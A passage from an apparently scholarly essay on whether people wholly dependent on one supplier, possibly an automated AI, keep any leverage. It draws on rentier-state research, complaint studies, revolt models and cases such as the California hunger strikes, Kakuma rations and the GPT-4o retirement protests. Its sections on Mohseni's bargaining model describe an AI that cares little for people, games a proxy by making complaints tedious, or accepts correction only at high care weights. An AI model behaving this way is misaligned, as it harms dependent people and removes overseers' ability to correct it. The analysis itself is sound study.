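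If Ross is right, people lose influence when their government stops needing their taxes, and they would presumably lose more if it needed nothing from them. If Haber and Menaldo are right, the loss of tax dependence does little by itself. That could be because need matters less to rulers than the game assumes, or because an oil state still needs soldiers, officials and many workers. Data on oil states cannot show which explanation is right, because no government has yet been able to do without people altogether. The null result lowers confidence that rulers act as the game predicts, but it is weak evidence that a fully automated supplier would be responsive. Norway's experience is more hopeful, because rules that people won while the state needed them have lasted since the oil arrived, though the state still needs most of its people.

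### How much people would have to be able to destroy

In the preprint *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) calculates how much leverage people would need for an AI that cares nothing for them to agree to leave them at least as well off as they were before AI. He treats humans and AI as two parties dividing one unit of resources, and uses the AI's "preferences" only as a summary of what it reliably does.

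He uses three quantities:

- **θ** is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without anything people supply. At 0 it depends on them completely, and at 1 it does not need them at all.
- **γ** is the cost people can impose if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and full productivity.
- **x_h** is the share of resources that would make people as well off as they were before AI.

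If talks fail, the AI is left with θ − γ of its full output, so it will not accept less than that, and people can get at most 1 − θ + γ. They can be as well off as before only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ

The AI also makes resources more productive in human hands, which lowers x_h. Mohseni gives people with a share x of resources the payoff 1 − e^(−sx), where s is that productivity. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. Setting the two payoffs equal gives sx = 1, so x_h = 1/s. If AI makes resources five times as productive, people need a fifth of them to get the same payoff as before.

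| Independence θ | Cost people can impose γ | Most the AI would give up | Enough for x_h = 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.15 | No |
| 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | No |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |

In the last two rows the AI is fully independent and the condition reduces to x_h < γ. If the AI does not care about people, they keep their earlier welfare only if they could destroy more than a fifth of everything the AI could produce. Even then, the AI would do better in a world without them and would provide for them only to avoid the damage.

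γ is the output people can destroy as a fraction of what the AI could produce, so it falls if the AI's output grows faster than people's power to destroy it. Suppose people can destroy 3 units when the AI could produce 10, so that γ is 0.3. If the AI comes to produce 100 and people can still destroy only 3, γ falls to 0.03. To keep their leverage, people would then need x_h to be below 0.03, which means that resources in human hands would have to be more than 33 times as productive as before AI. This leverage lasts only if people's power to do damage, multiplied by the gain in human productivity from AI, keeps pace with the AI's own output. Mohseni gives reasons for assuming that it won't, but this does not follow from the model.

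Meeting the condition only makes a mutually beneficial deal possible. In Mohseni's limiting case, an AI with all the bargaining power gives people no more than they would have if talks failed, unless it has to give them more to keep them productive. Suppose a breakdown would cost them half their earlier welfare and a twentieth of the resources is enough to keep them working. With s at 5, the AI would then leave them with half of what they had before, even if it could produce nothing without them. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values. The condition held in 62 percent of them, but people got a mutually beneficial deal from an AI that did not care about them in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

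The AI's need for somebody also doesn't help any one person much. If several groups could supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. In one of Mohseni's examples, the 5 percent of the population who control the chips and other inputs that the AI depends on keep their earlier welfare without any care from the AI until θ passes 0.92. The other 95 percent need a good deal of care when θ is only 0.5. At θ = 0.5, the gap between the groups comes entirely from Mohseni's assumptions that the 95 percent have less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown.

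### A supplier that cares

People do not need to threaten a supplier that wants them to live well. States already support many people whose work they do not need. Carvalho notes that poverty among older Americans fell from 30 to 13 percent between 1967 and 2000, and that researchers attribute all of the decline to higher Social Security benefits. But retired people vote, and the workers who paid for the benefits expected to grow old themselves, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase in benefits was due to kindness.

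Mohseni agrees that care can replace leverage, and asks how much of it would be needed. He writes α for the weight that the AI gives to people's welfare, with 1 − α for its other goal. Let κ be how much of that goal it achieves per unit of resources. When the AI is fully independent and has all the bargaining power, people keep more than their earlier welfare only if

α > κ / (κ + u′)

where u′ is how much people would gain from a little more when they have exactly x_h. With s at 5, u′ is about 1.84. The weight must then exceed 0.84 if κ is 10, and 0.98 if κ is 100. The particular figures depend on the units in which one measures the two payoffs. The direction is more informative: a more capable AI gives up more of its other goal with every acre it leaves to people, so the same degree of care secures less for them.

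This requires a goal that can always use more resources. If the AI's other goal could be satisfied, or if human productivity grew as fast as κ, the necessary weight would stay well below 1, at about 0.73 if s and κ were always equal. A sole supplier built to feed and house people might also have no competing goal, which would make even a very high α plausible. The reply then depends on whether the system has the aim its builders intended, or whether the people who control it share that aim.

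Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites for the opposing view, argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni grants that people would keep what they had if the AI could get all it wanted without taking anything of theirs. But this helps only people who have something of their own to live on. Those who depend on a sole supplier have no farms to go back to, so they would starve if it merely left them alone.

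An AI may also learn to care about something measurable that only partly follows people's welfare, such as calories delivered or complaints received. A system that cared about reducing complaints could do so by making it tedious to complain. In Mohseni's formula, a weight of 0.9 on a measure that captures half of the changes in welfare is equivalent to a weight of about 0.82 on welfare itself.

Whoever or whatever cares about the residents must also keep caring through upgrades and changes of control. Mohseni supposes that versions of an AI spread in proportion to the resources they keep. A version that leaves people a fifth of its resources then spreads more slowly than one that leaves them nothing, unless monitors take enough from the selfish version. If they catch it half the time, they must remove more than two fifths of its resources each time. A sole supplier would face less of this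 pressure than competing systems would, but its operators would still replace old versions with new ones, and they might prefer those that gave less to residents.

People may want to be able to correct their supplier as well as to live comfortably. Mohseni adds this desire to a version of the model in which the AI's other goal is limited and no amount of consumption makes up for losing all control. Suppose people give control half the weight in their welfare and the AI's other goal is fully met. If they would use complete control to correct the AI nine times in ten, the AI must give their welfare a weight of at least 0.64 before it accepts correction. If they would correct it one time in ten, a weight of 0.17 is enough. A moderately caring supplier might therefore let people complain as long as their complaints seldom changed anything.

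## Whether people who cannot leave speak up or fall silent

When people cannot leave a supplier that lets them complain, they may complain a great deal or hardly at all. In chapter 3, Hirschman predicts that they will complain a great deal. The people who complain best are often the first to leave, as the peanut shippers with the most at stake were. If nobody can leave, these people also have to stay and argue.

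People who cannot leave may also fall silent. Some may see that the supplier has no reason to listen and decide that complaining is a waste of time. Others may come to think that what they cannot change is not so bad. Counting complaints would not distinguish the two groups, but people who have given up are still dissatisfied and may protest as soon as they see a chance of success, while those who have come to like what they have see nothing to protest about.

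Researchers were slow to test these predictions. Dowding, John and colleagues (2000) reviewed three decades of work on Hirschman's ideas and called the results "somewhat disappointing". They thought exit, voice and loyalty each covered several different things, which made it hard to derive testable predictions. Later studies have had better data, but none observed people who had no alternative at all.

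### When one company dominates

Airlines are a convenient test because the same airline may run most of the flights from one city and very few from another, and because the American government publishes how late each flight was. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) uses 3.86 million tweets sent to or about seven large American airlines between August 2012 and July 2014. About a third came from users whose profiles named a city with a major airport. For each airline in each city, Gans and colleagues compared the number of tweets each day with the number of flights that were cancelled or left more than 15 minutes late.

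The study compares airlines in the same city on the same day, so a snowstorm that delays everybody doesn't affect the result. It also measures each airline against its own usual numbers there, since large airlines get more tweets than small ones. When delays worsened by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much something usually varies, tweets rose by 0.078 standard deviations. That is a small effect, but it grew with the airline's share of the market. The increase in tweets was about 85 percent larger for an airline with 30 to 50 percent of a city's flights than for one with less than 15 percent, and more than twice as large for an airline with over half. *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2021), the journal version of the study, reports the same pattern.

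This looks like Hirschman's chapter 3, since people complain more where it is harder to avoid the airline. Gans and colleagues give a different explanation. A dominant airline charges higher fares, so it loses more when a customer goes elsewhere and has more reason to placate one who complains. In their model, a customer whose purchase goes wrong can complain, at some cost in time and trouble, and the firm can then offer a concession such as a voucher. The customer will leave if the firm offers nothing. Let *m* be the firm's profit on each purchase before any concessions, *s* the chance that a purchase goes wrong, and δ the value to the firm of a dollar of profit on the next purchase, compared with a dollar now. The largest concession worth making is then

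δ*m* / (1 − δ(1 − *s*))

Suppose one purchase in ten goes wrong and δ is 0.9. A firm that earns $20 on each purchase would concede up to about $95 to keep the customer, while one that earns $2 would concede up to about $9.50. If complaining takes $30 worth of trouble, customers will complain only to the first firm. In a very competitive market, no firm earns enough from a customer to make complaining worthwhile.

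The formula works only if customers can carry out the threat to leave. Under a pure monopoly, customers who get no concession come "crawling back", as Gans and colleagues put it, because they have nowhere else to buy. The firm keeps their money whether or not it responds to complaints, so they may not bother to complain. In the model, voice therefore grows as a market narrows to a few firms but may collapse when only one is left.

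Some of the evidence favours this explanation over a simple lack of alternatives. Airlines publicly answered 21 percent of the tweets, and were more likely to answer people from cities where they ran over 30 percent of the flights, or people who mentioned a frequent-flier programme. Gans and colleagues could not see private replies, so the pattern of answers is only suggestive. The study also does not establish that complaining improved anything. In slides published by the FTC (2016), the American competition and consumer-protection agency, a discussant noted that the study explains how much voice there is, and asked whether voice helps to discipline firms.

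The finding that voice doubles when an airline has half the market does not imply that it would be higher still when one system has all of it. Only about 5 percent of the airline-city pairs had an airline with more than half the flights, and many of those travellers could still book with a rival, drive or stay at home. A sole supplier's customers cannot credibly threaten to leave, and *m* is zero or negative because the supplier earns nothing from them. On this model they would complain only if they enjoyed it or wanted to warn others, which Gans and colleagues acknowledge are sometimes people's reasons for complaining.

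Evidence from telephone companies is closer to Hirschman's prediction. *Can you hear me now?* (Beard, Macher and Mayo, 2015) studied American local telephone service between 1996 and 2006, as customers gained more companies to choose from. After accounting for what customers thought of the service, it found that markets with more competition produced fewer complaints to the Federal Communications Commission, the national regulator. An earlier version of the study, *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, concluded that theory alone could not settle whether competition should raise or lower complaints, but that the data gave considerable support to Hirschman's conjecture that switching replaces complaining.

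These customers, however, were complaining to a regulator, which did not depend on their telephone bills and could make rules for the company. A complaint might therefore be worth making even if the company had no reason to care, which may be why the customers of a near-monopoly did not fall silent. People who depend on a sole supplier would have a similar reason to speak up if an independent body could overrule it, and much less reason if the only complaints office belonged to the supplier.

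### Patients and parents in Britain

*Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model* (James and John, 2021) tested two of the opposing predictions in one experiment. The "available alternatives" hypothesis is that people complain most when they have no other provider, and complain less as the number of alternatives grows. The "effective voice" hypothesis is that people complain most when they have just one alternative, because they expect the provider to ignore them if they have none and would rather switch if they have several.

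In July 2018, 1,528 British adults read about a once outstanding doctors' practice that had become much worse. A third learned that there was no other practice within five miles, a third that there was one, and the rest that there were four. They then answered questions, on a scale from 0 to 10, about complaining alone or with other patients.

The results gave little support to either hypothesis. The number of alternatives made no detectable difference to how much people would complain, alone or with others. People with more alternatives were also no more confident that complaining would work, although the "effective voice" hypothesis depends on that belief.

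With about 500 people in each group, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.18 standard deviations, or about half a point on the scale if the answers varied as much as the respondents' satisfaction ratings did. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. James and John registered their hypotheses publicly in September 2018, two months after the survey closed, so the registration does not prove that they chose the hypotheses before seeing the data. This matters less than usual because they found no support for their main predictions.

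A more serious doubt is that respondents may not have reacted to an imagined lack of choice as they would to a real one. James and John suspect that people with little choice where they live may not have responded to the alternatives described to them, and they found some signs that Londoners, who have more doctors near them, responded more. The practice in the story also had more reason to keep its patients than a sole supplier would, because the government pays British practices partly by the number of patients, even when they have no rival nearby.

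In the experiment's second stage, half the respondents read that the practice had admitted the decline and was working to put it right. This raised their satisfaction by 3.3 points out of 10, a very large effect, although the service in the story had not improved. Among those who had another practice to go to, it also reduced the intention to leave by 1.1 points. A sole supplier could easily send such a reply to everybody, and complaints might then fall only because people were waiting for it to keep its promise. The survey ended before respondents could learn whether the practice had done so.

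Dowding and John (2008), in *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework*, surveyed about 4,000 British internet users about services they actually used, to find out whether people who were locked in to public services complained more. To identify locked-in parents, they asked those whose children were not at private schools whether they would choose a private school if their income rose by £20,000 a year, twice the assumed fee. They counted parents who said yes as locked in, because these parents wanted to leave the state schools but could not afford to.

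Dowding and John recorded whether people had attended a public meeting, joined a demonstration, signed a petition or met neighbours to lobby. The locked-in parents were a little more likely than the others to have done at least two of these (14.5 percent, compared with 10.8 percent), but also slightly more likely to have done none (about 63 percent).

The results for complaints conflict. In simple comparisons, parents who were locked in to state schools complained more, while being locked in to public health care made little difference. When Dowding and John controlled for age, work, housing, satisfaction with the council and the number of services people used, being locked in to schools no longer predicted complaints, but being locked in to health care did. A strong and general effect of lacking exit on voice should not depend so much on the service and the method. Dowding and John describe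 the effects as small.

They found clearer evidence that people who expect to leave are less likely to vote in local elections. Among those very likely to move house, 63 percent had voted, compared with 81 percent of those very unlikely to move. The difference remained after they allowed for age, income and education. But people who planned to move were no less likely to complain about services. Preventing people from leaving might therefore raise turnout somewhat by giving everyone a longer stake in the place, but it would not necessarily lead more people to complain.

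Belonging to groups mattered far more than being able to leave. In Dowding and John's study, age, income, education and satisfaction with the council explained about 3 percent of the differences in political activity. Adding membership of groups such as churches, sports clubs and trade unions, along with trust and knowing the neighbours, raised this to 18 percent. Some of the increase is almost automatic, since groups organize many of the activities counted. Still, the result suggests that people who know one another are more likely to act together, whatever their other options.

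Full automation would remove workplaces and with them trade unions, but it would give people more time for everything else, including other groups. Dowding and John, following the political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell, distinguish "vertical" voice, which goes to the provider, from "horizontal" voice, which passes between the people the provider serves. A sole supplier that wanted fewer protests might welcome individual complaints, because they help it find problems, while making it harder for people to talk to one another. The number of complaints it received would then be a misleading measure of how free people were to speak.

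### Coming to accept what cannot be changed

The studies so far assume that people know when they are dissatisfied. Psychologists who study "system justification", the tendency to see existing arrangements as fair because they exist, have questioned whether people who cannot leave still see their situation as bad.

Laurin, Shepherd and Kay (2010), in *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo*, ran three experiments on the effects of closing a border. People who read that their country would be hard to leave defended it more strongly, even in matters unrelated to migration, such as relations between men and women. This is the opposite of what one would expect from chapter 3, because the restriction seems to have weakened the grievances that people would otherwise have complained about.

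Other psychological research had found that people resent restrictions and want a forbidden thing more, a response known as reactance. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that the response depends on how certain the restriction is. In one of their two studies, participants read about a plan to lower speed limits in cities. When the lower limits were certain to take effect, participants viewed them more favourably than a control group did and cared less about the freedom they would lose. When there was a small chance that the limits would not take effect, participants viewed them less favourably than the control group did and valued the freedom more.

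If this holds more widely, people would accept a system they had no chance of leaving but grow angry at one they had a slight chance of leaving. Protest could then rise sharply when a small chance of escape first appeared, as it did in East Germany after Hungary opened its border. Clark and colleagues attribute the same protests to East Germans' new power to leave, which implies that East Germans were already dissatisfied. The two explanations differ about what people thought before the border opened, which is hard to establish because honest answers were dangerous under the dictatorship.

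Laboratory results of this kind need independent replication, especially when participants read a short text and answer questions minutes later. Laurin later tested the idea outside the laboratory. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) compared opinions just before and just after a change took effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably in the days after it began, Ontarians did the same with a smoking ban, and so did Americans with Donald Trump's presidency. The changes had been announced long before, so new information is unlikely to explain the shift. But these studies come from the same researcher, and they extend the earlier ones without repeating them. They also measure average opinion, which can become more favourable even when there are very large protests, such as the marches by millions of Americans against Trump the day after his inauguration.

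A lowered speed limit is also a much smaller restriction than lifelong dependence on one system. People might accept a minor inconvenience but not a cold flat, which stays cold however they think about it. People could also be certain that they cannot leave a sole supplier but uncertain about its particular decisions. If it sometimes moved families that asked to be moved, a bad flat would be the uncertain kind of restriction, which people resent. They might then accept the supplier, since they could see no way to live without it, but argue fiercely about the flats. Protest would then depend on how often the supplier revised its decisions, and one that never did so might face less protest than a more responsive one, though nobody has tested this combination.

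People may complain least about problems they think are permanent, so their silence would be a poor guide to how well they live. A well-meaning supplier that relied on complaints to find its mistakes could overlook these problems. It could ask people directly, but they might honestly say they accept something they would have rejected if they had thought they had a choice.

### Loyalty to a supplier that nobody can leave

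Hirschman concluded that it makes no sense to speak of loyalty to an organization with an unbreakable monopoly, because loyalty postpones exit and so requires that exit be possible. Staying with a declining grocer is evidence of some attachment to the shop if there is a better one across the road, but not if there is no other grocer.

Critics thought the concept of loyalty was weak even in ordinary markets. The political theorist Brian Barry called it an "equation filler" in his 1974 review of the book. As Gehlbach reports, Barry objected that loyalty normally means a commitment to a group's welfare, which may include trying to change the group, rather than mere reluctance to leave. Barry also observed that people who are merely reluctant to leave may "suffer in silence", in which case loyalty would produce neither exit nor voice.

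In Gehlbach's model, loyalty can work as a tax on exit, which makes leaving feel worse and so lowers the exit payoff q_C. It can also work as a subsidy to voice, which makes protesting less of a burden and so lowers the cost of organizing w. Both can lead people to organize, but they have opposite effects on how well off people are.

In the earlier example, people keep quiet and get their exit payoff of 0.3, because organizing would cost 0.35 and add only 0.3. If they become attached to the supplier and would feel leaving as a loss of 0.2, their exit payoff falls to 0.1. Organizing becomes worthwhile and they win a policy of 0.5, but subtracting the 0.35 cost of organizing leaves them with only 0.15. If their attachment instead makes organizing feel easier and lowers its cost to 0.25, they organize and win 0.6, which leaves them with 0.35, more than they had when they were silent.

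Loyalty cannot tax exit when there is only one supplier, which gives Hirschman's remark an exact meaning. It can still subsidize voice, because people may care enough about a place or an institution to spend their evenings trying to improve it, whether or not they could leave. This is close to what Barry means by loyalty. But such loyalty would make people more willing to protest without increasing what they could win from a supplier that does not need them.

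Attachment could also make people quieter. Someone who is grateful to the supplier, or trusts it to have good reasons, may feel that complaining is rude. In Gehlbach's terms this would raise w, a third possibility that he does not discuss. The British survey gives a faint hint of this, since people who trusted others were less likely to complain about public services after Dowding and John allowed for other differences. But that was trust in people generally, and trust in a supplier might work differently.

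Researchers would also have trouble measuring loyalty to a sole supplier. James and John measured loyalty by how many years patients had spent with their doctor and how rarely they switched other services. On both measures, everybody who depended on one system would count as perfectly loyal, including those who hated it. Gehlbach suggests that poor treatment of loyal people is a sign that loyalty acts as a tax on exit, while protest without poor treatment is a sign that it acts as a subsidy to voice. That test also fails here, because a sole supplier could treat people badly even if they felt no loyalty.

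The remaining method is to ask people how they feel, but the answers would be hard to interpret. Professed affection might reflect good service, fear of what the supplier would do after a bad answer, or the kind of acceptance that Laurin and colleagues found in people who thought they could not leave. A researcher could learn more from what people did that took time and effort, such as volunteering to repair a shared building or spending months planning a better clinic. Even these acts would more often express attachment to neighbours and a place than to the supplier. Dowding and John define loyalty as ties to an area through family, friends and upbringing, and they found that people with more such ties took part more. People can have these ties without any choice of supplier, and the supplier can weaken them by deciding who lives next to whom.

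## What protest can win without the threat of leaving

Neighbours with strong ties may organize well and still get nothing, because a supplier can listen to them without changing anything. But Hirschman thought people who cannot leave had more influence than economists supposed, and in chapter 6 of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* he wrote that those with nowhere else to go "are not powerless but influential".

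### Captive members

Hirschman was arguing against a theory of elections associated with the economists Harold Hotelling and Anthony Downs. If voters stand along a line from left to right, two competing parties will move towards the centre. The left-wing party can ignore voters at the far left, because the other party is even further from them. Hirschman replied that these captive voters have the strongest motive to pressure their own party, by filling its meetings, giving it money and pestering its leaders. In 1964 the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater, who stood well to the right of most voters and lost heavily.

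Captive voters have this influence because the party needs things from them. Suppose moving towards the centre would gain the party two percent of the vote, but its disheartened activists would stop canvassing and it would lose three percent. The party does better to stay where it is. Hirschman also relied on the political scientist Robert Dahl's observation that most citizens leave most of their political resources unused in ordinary times, so they have reserves when something vital is at stake. Those reserves have to include something leaders want or fear to lose, such as votes, money or work. In the automated economy people would have plenty of spare time, but a sole supplier needs no canvassers. They would have votes only if somebody had given them a say in how the supplier was run.

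Schoppa extends the argument from party members to citizens in general. He argues that governments respond to exit only when leaving is very easy, and respond strongly to voice only when leaving is very hard. In between, leaving is hard enough to deter people, but they still have too little reason to organize, so the government can ignore them. He thinks school vouchers may put parents in this position. Most schools serve a limited area and many families hesitate to send small children far, so parents may have only a few schools to choose from. Schoppa sketches these relationships as curves and calls for experiments to test them.

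He explains why people with no way out might act together by borrowing from Luis Medina, who studies how protests spread. Medina's example is a dictator who wonders whether he can safely raise water charges fivefold. Nobody can stop drinking water or find it cheaper elsewhere. Someone deciding whether to protest might reason as follows. Joining a protest that succeeds is worth *b* to her, and joining one that fails costs her *c*, so she joins if she thinks the chance of success is above

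*c* / (*b* + *c*)

If *b* and *c* are equal, she needs a better than even chance of success. If the new charges make joining a successful protest worth four times as much, a chance of just over one in five is enough. Each person who joins makes success seem more likely to the others, so a small protest can grow quickly.

Here *b* must be what she gains by joining, because people who stay at home will also pay less for water if the protest succeeds. Hirschman came to think that people sometimes value taking part for its own sake, and *b* could include that value.

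Schoppa also offers a reason why a ruler would give way. A ruler who doesn't know how much people will bear can double the water charges, then triple them, and pull back when people start to organize. Peasants have seldom been strong enough to overthrow a ruler, but research that Schoppa cites found that brief rebellions led some rulers to lower taxes. Rulers of farming societies were also more likely to set up councils where they struggled to judge how much tax the land could bear.

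All these rulers had something to lose, whether next year's harvest, the throne or, in a democracy, the next election. Schoppa's citizens with no way out therefore resemble the people in the second row of Gehlbach's table, who can't leave but whose supplier would have nothing without them. Schoppa's argument is a good reason to doubt that captive people are always weak. But it doesn't apply to the third row, where the supplier hardly needs the people, unless the supplier wants the information protest provides for their sake or the protesters can do it some harm.

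### Disruption and the threat of revolt

People whose work nobody needs can still block roads, occupy buildings and break machines. The cost *k* represented this disruption in the standoff between people and a supplier that sets the terms alone. Mohseni's γ measures the damage people could do if bargaining broke down altogether.

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson tried to explain why nineteenth-century European elites, under threat of revolt, gave poor people the vote when they could have given them money. They argue that poor people can threaten revolt only occasionally, perhaps during a war or a slump. Once the danger passes, the elite has no reason to keep paying. The poor can foresee this, so they don't trust a promise of future payments.

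A stripped-down version of the model shows when payments fail. Suppose the economy produces 1 each year, and people are able to revolt in any given year with probability *q*. A revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys a fraction μ of output and leaves people with the rest. People value next year's income at β times this year's. The most the elite can do without changing the political system is to hand over everything in the dangerous years, since it will pay nothing in the others. To people in a dangerous year, that is worth

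1 + β*q* / (1 − β)

and a revolt is worth (1 − μ) / (1 − β). Payments are therefore enough to prevent revolt only if

μ ≥ β(1 − *q*)

Suppose β is 0.9 and a revolt would destroy 40 percent of output. If people can revolt in six years out of ten, the right-hand side is 0.36, which is below 0.4, so payments will keep the peace. If they can revolt in only one year out of ten, it is 0.81. Even the whole of this year's output would not buy them off, so the elite has to offer something that lasts. The vote lasts because it gives the poor a say over taxes even in years when they cannot threaten a revolt. Oddly, the poor may win lasting rights, rather than just money, when they can seldom revolt.

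A sole supplier would have much less to fear. If nobody could run the machines after a revolt, μ would be close to 1, and small payments would do. The smallest payment that keeps the peace in a dangerous year is

(1 − μ) / (1 − β(1 − *q*))

With μ at 0.95 and *q* at 0.1, this comes to about a quarter of a year's output, paid one year in ten, or less than 3 percent of output on average. If better surveillance cut *q* to 0.01, the average would fall below half a percent. In their later book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson also let the elite repress a revolt at a cost. The elite does so when repression costs less than conceding, and machines that do the work of soldiers could make repression cost very little.

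So on this model people would do best to demand lasting rights while a revolt or general strike would still hurt those in power. For a society moving towards full automation, that probably means demanding them before machines can do everything. If people win concessions later, under a temporary threat, they may lose them once the threat ends.

### Refusing what the supplier provides

In chapter 7 of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman noted that customers often boycott a firm when they have nowhere else to buy but can do without its goods for a while. A system that supplies every good would lose nothing from a boycott unless the people who run it judge their success by how many people use what it provides.

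A hunger strike can work without reducing the supplier's sales if somebody minds the strikers' suffering enough. In the earlier formula, a protest wins (*k* − *c*)/2, where *k* is the harm to the supplier and *c* the harm to the protesters. Suppose the strike harms the supplier only because it minds the strikers' suffering, at a rate *a*, so that *k* = *ac*. The strike then wins (*a* − 1)*c*/2, which is positive only if *a* is above 1, meaning that the supplier, or somebody who can overrule it, minds the strikers' hunger more than they do. This can happen because people who strike on principle may count their own hunger lightly. But if the supplier is indifferent and nobody can overrule it, it can let them starve.

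### Rules, votes and appeals

People could also rely on a rule that entitles them to certain treatment, such as a minimum ration or a hearing before the supplier moves them to another town. A rule binds the supplier only if somebody can decide whether the supplier has broken it and make the supplier comply. A court that depends on the supplier for its electricity, records and bailiffs can find that the supplier broke the rule but may be unable to enforce its decision. Elections raise the same problem. They matter much less if the winners can only give advice than if they take control of the machines.

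Protesters can appeal to the supplier's own aims without any means of enforcement, but this works only if the supplier already wants roughly what they want and has misjudged how to get it. For example, residents might show that a new clinic is too far away for the people who most need it. The appeal fails if the supplier already knows this and wants something else.

No real case isolates any of these means of pressure, but three partly resemble life under a sole supplier. In each, people depended on a provider that could manage without them.

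### The California hunger strikes

Prisoners cannot leave, and the prison gains nothing from having them as customers. California kept some prisoners in solitary confinement for years in Security Housing Units, such as the one at Pelican Bay. The ACLU (2015), an American civil-liberties organization acting for the prisoners, says a prisoner could be sent there because his name was on a list of gang members in someone else's cell, or because he owned artwork that officials linked to a gang. The main way out was "debriefing", which meant telling officials what he knew about the gang. Prisoners went on hunger strike in 2011, and the prison department then changed some of its rules but kept debriefing.

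They began another strike on 8 July 2013. Their demands included an end to debriefing, group punishment and long-term isolation. More than 30,000 prisoners refused meals on the first day, according to Truthout's *Two Years After Hunger Strike, California Settlement May Release 2000 Prisoners*. The number fell steadily, and in August a federal judge allowed the state to feed strikers against their will. The strikers stopped after 60 days, when two state legislators promised to hold hearings. They had won a public discussion, but the department had not agreed to their demands.

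The larger change came two years later through a lawsuit. According to the ACLU's *Ashker v. Governor of California*, the prisoners defeated the state's attempt to have the case dismissed and won the right to sue as a class, on behalf of everyone in their position. The state settled in 2015, agreeing to stop putting prisoners in solitary for gang membership alone, to limit how long anyone could stay in solitary at Pelican Bay, and to provide a separate unit, without isolation, for prisoners who would be in danger elsewhere. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Landmark Agreement Ends Indeterminate Long-Term Solitary Confinement in California* adds that the prisoners' representatives would meet regularly with the department and that a judge would oversee the agreement.

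Most of these accounts come from the prisoners' own lawyers, who had reason to praise their clients. Even so, they do not credit the strikes with forcing the state to give way. Carol Strickman, one of the lawyers, said that the 2011 strike won support inside and outside the prisons for a legal challenge. Two others said that the strikes had made solitary confinement a political issue (Common Dreams, 2015). The state may have settled because it feared losing at trial, or because it had already begun to change its policy.

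The refused meals did the prison department little harm. The strike mattered because federal judges could enforce the constitution against the state, and because legislators answered to voters outside the prisons, many of whom had read about the strike in the news. The strikers could not vote. Without a court, they might have got only the kind of policy change that followed the 2011 strikes, which left debriefing in place.

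### Rations in Kakuma

The Kakuma refugee camp, in the dry north-west of Kenya, is closer to a sole supplier in what it provides. *Rethinking refugee differentiated assistance model* (Refugee Law Initiative, 2025) puts the population of the camp and the neighbouring Kalobeyei settlement at about 307,000. Kenya has long required most refugees to live in camps, and few can work legally, so many depend on food from the UN's World Food Programme (WFP).

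The agencies have used that dependence to punish refugees. *Rights in Exile* (2005), by the lawyer Guglielmo Verdirame and the anthropologist Barbara Harrell-Bond, describes how agencies stopped distributing food to the whole camp in the 1990s after some refugees destroyed enclosures meant for a headcount. Refugees who had damaged nothing went hungry too. In Nash's terms, this made the standoff much worse for the refugees and hardly worse for the agencies. The dispute was about control, and the agencies were under no pressure to give it up.

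The recent protests were about the amount of food. WFP says it has repeatedly changed the size of rations to match its funds, and from February 2025 refugees received 40 percent of a full ration. In March, hundreds gathered outside the UN compound in a peaceful protest that turned violent (Langat, 2025, *US aid cuts cause uproar over food shortages in Kenyan refugee camp*). The protest did not restore the rations. By June, refugees were getting 3 kilograms of rice a month, a third of what the UN recommends, and the monthly cash payments had ended. A WFP official told The Christian Science Monitor that without new funding by August, only the most vulnerable could expect any help.

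Protests broke out again on 28 July. Citizen Digital's *One dead, two police officers injured as protests erupt at Kakuma* (2025) carried an unconfirmed AFP report of at least one death. The agencies were also moving from equal rations to aid based on each household's assessed need. The Refugee Law Initiative article questions whether the assessments are fair and accurate. Dividing people into categories can also weaken protest, because a household in a better category has something to lose by joining its neighbours. The agencies may not intend this effect.

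WFP had too little money to meet the protesters' demand, even if they had persuaded it. More money depended on donor governments, above all the United States, which had frozen aid. Refugees can embarrass a foreign government through the press, but they don't vote in its elections or pay its taxes. Some left instead, and the University of Washington's *Aid Funding Cuts and Malnutrition Force Kakuma Refugees Back to South Sudan* describes people who returned to the country they had fled. Each departure leaves slightly more food for everyone else, so leaving puts no pressure on an agency that doesn't have enough.

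A fully automated supplier with plenty of food would have no such excuse and would probably feed people unless it had some reason not to, so Kakuma in 2025 is a poor guide on that point. The 1990s episode is closer to what people might face, because the agencies used food to enforce their rules and refugees had nothing comparable to withhold.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made its new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o, which many people had used daily for more than a year. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o, but only for paying subscribers.

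Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest over GPT-4o. Some users had built their work around the model, and more described it as a friend or companion. Of the posts that complained of losing a choice, 28 percent mentioned rights, compared with 15 percent of the others. Users could have switched to another company's model, and a few said they would. But Lai argues that exit seemed closed to many of them because the companion they valued existed only on OpenAI's system, which left them only voice. The posts came from just 381 accounts, which may not have been typical of users.

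OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, even though the campaign to keep it had grown. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August to March and found that activity peaked around the retirement. Of the posts that made a clear demand, 46 percent wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42 percent wanted access to GPT-4o. These percentages are approximate because Wu used an AI model to classify the posts and has checked only part of the coding so far.

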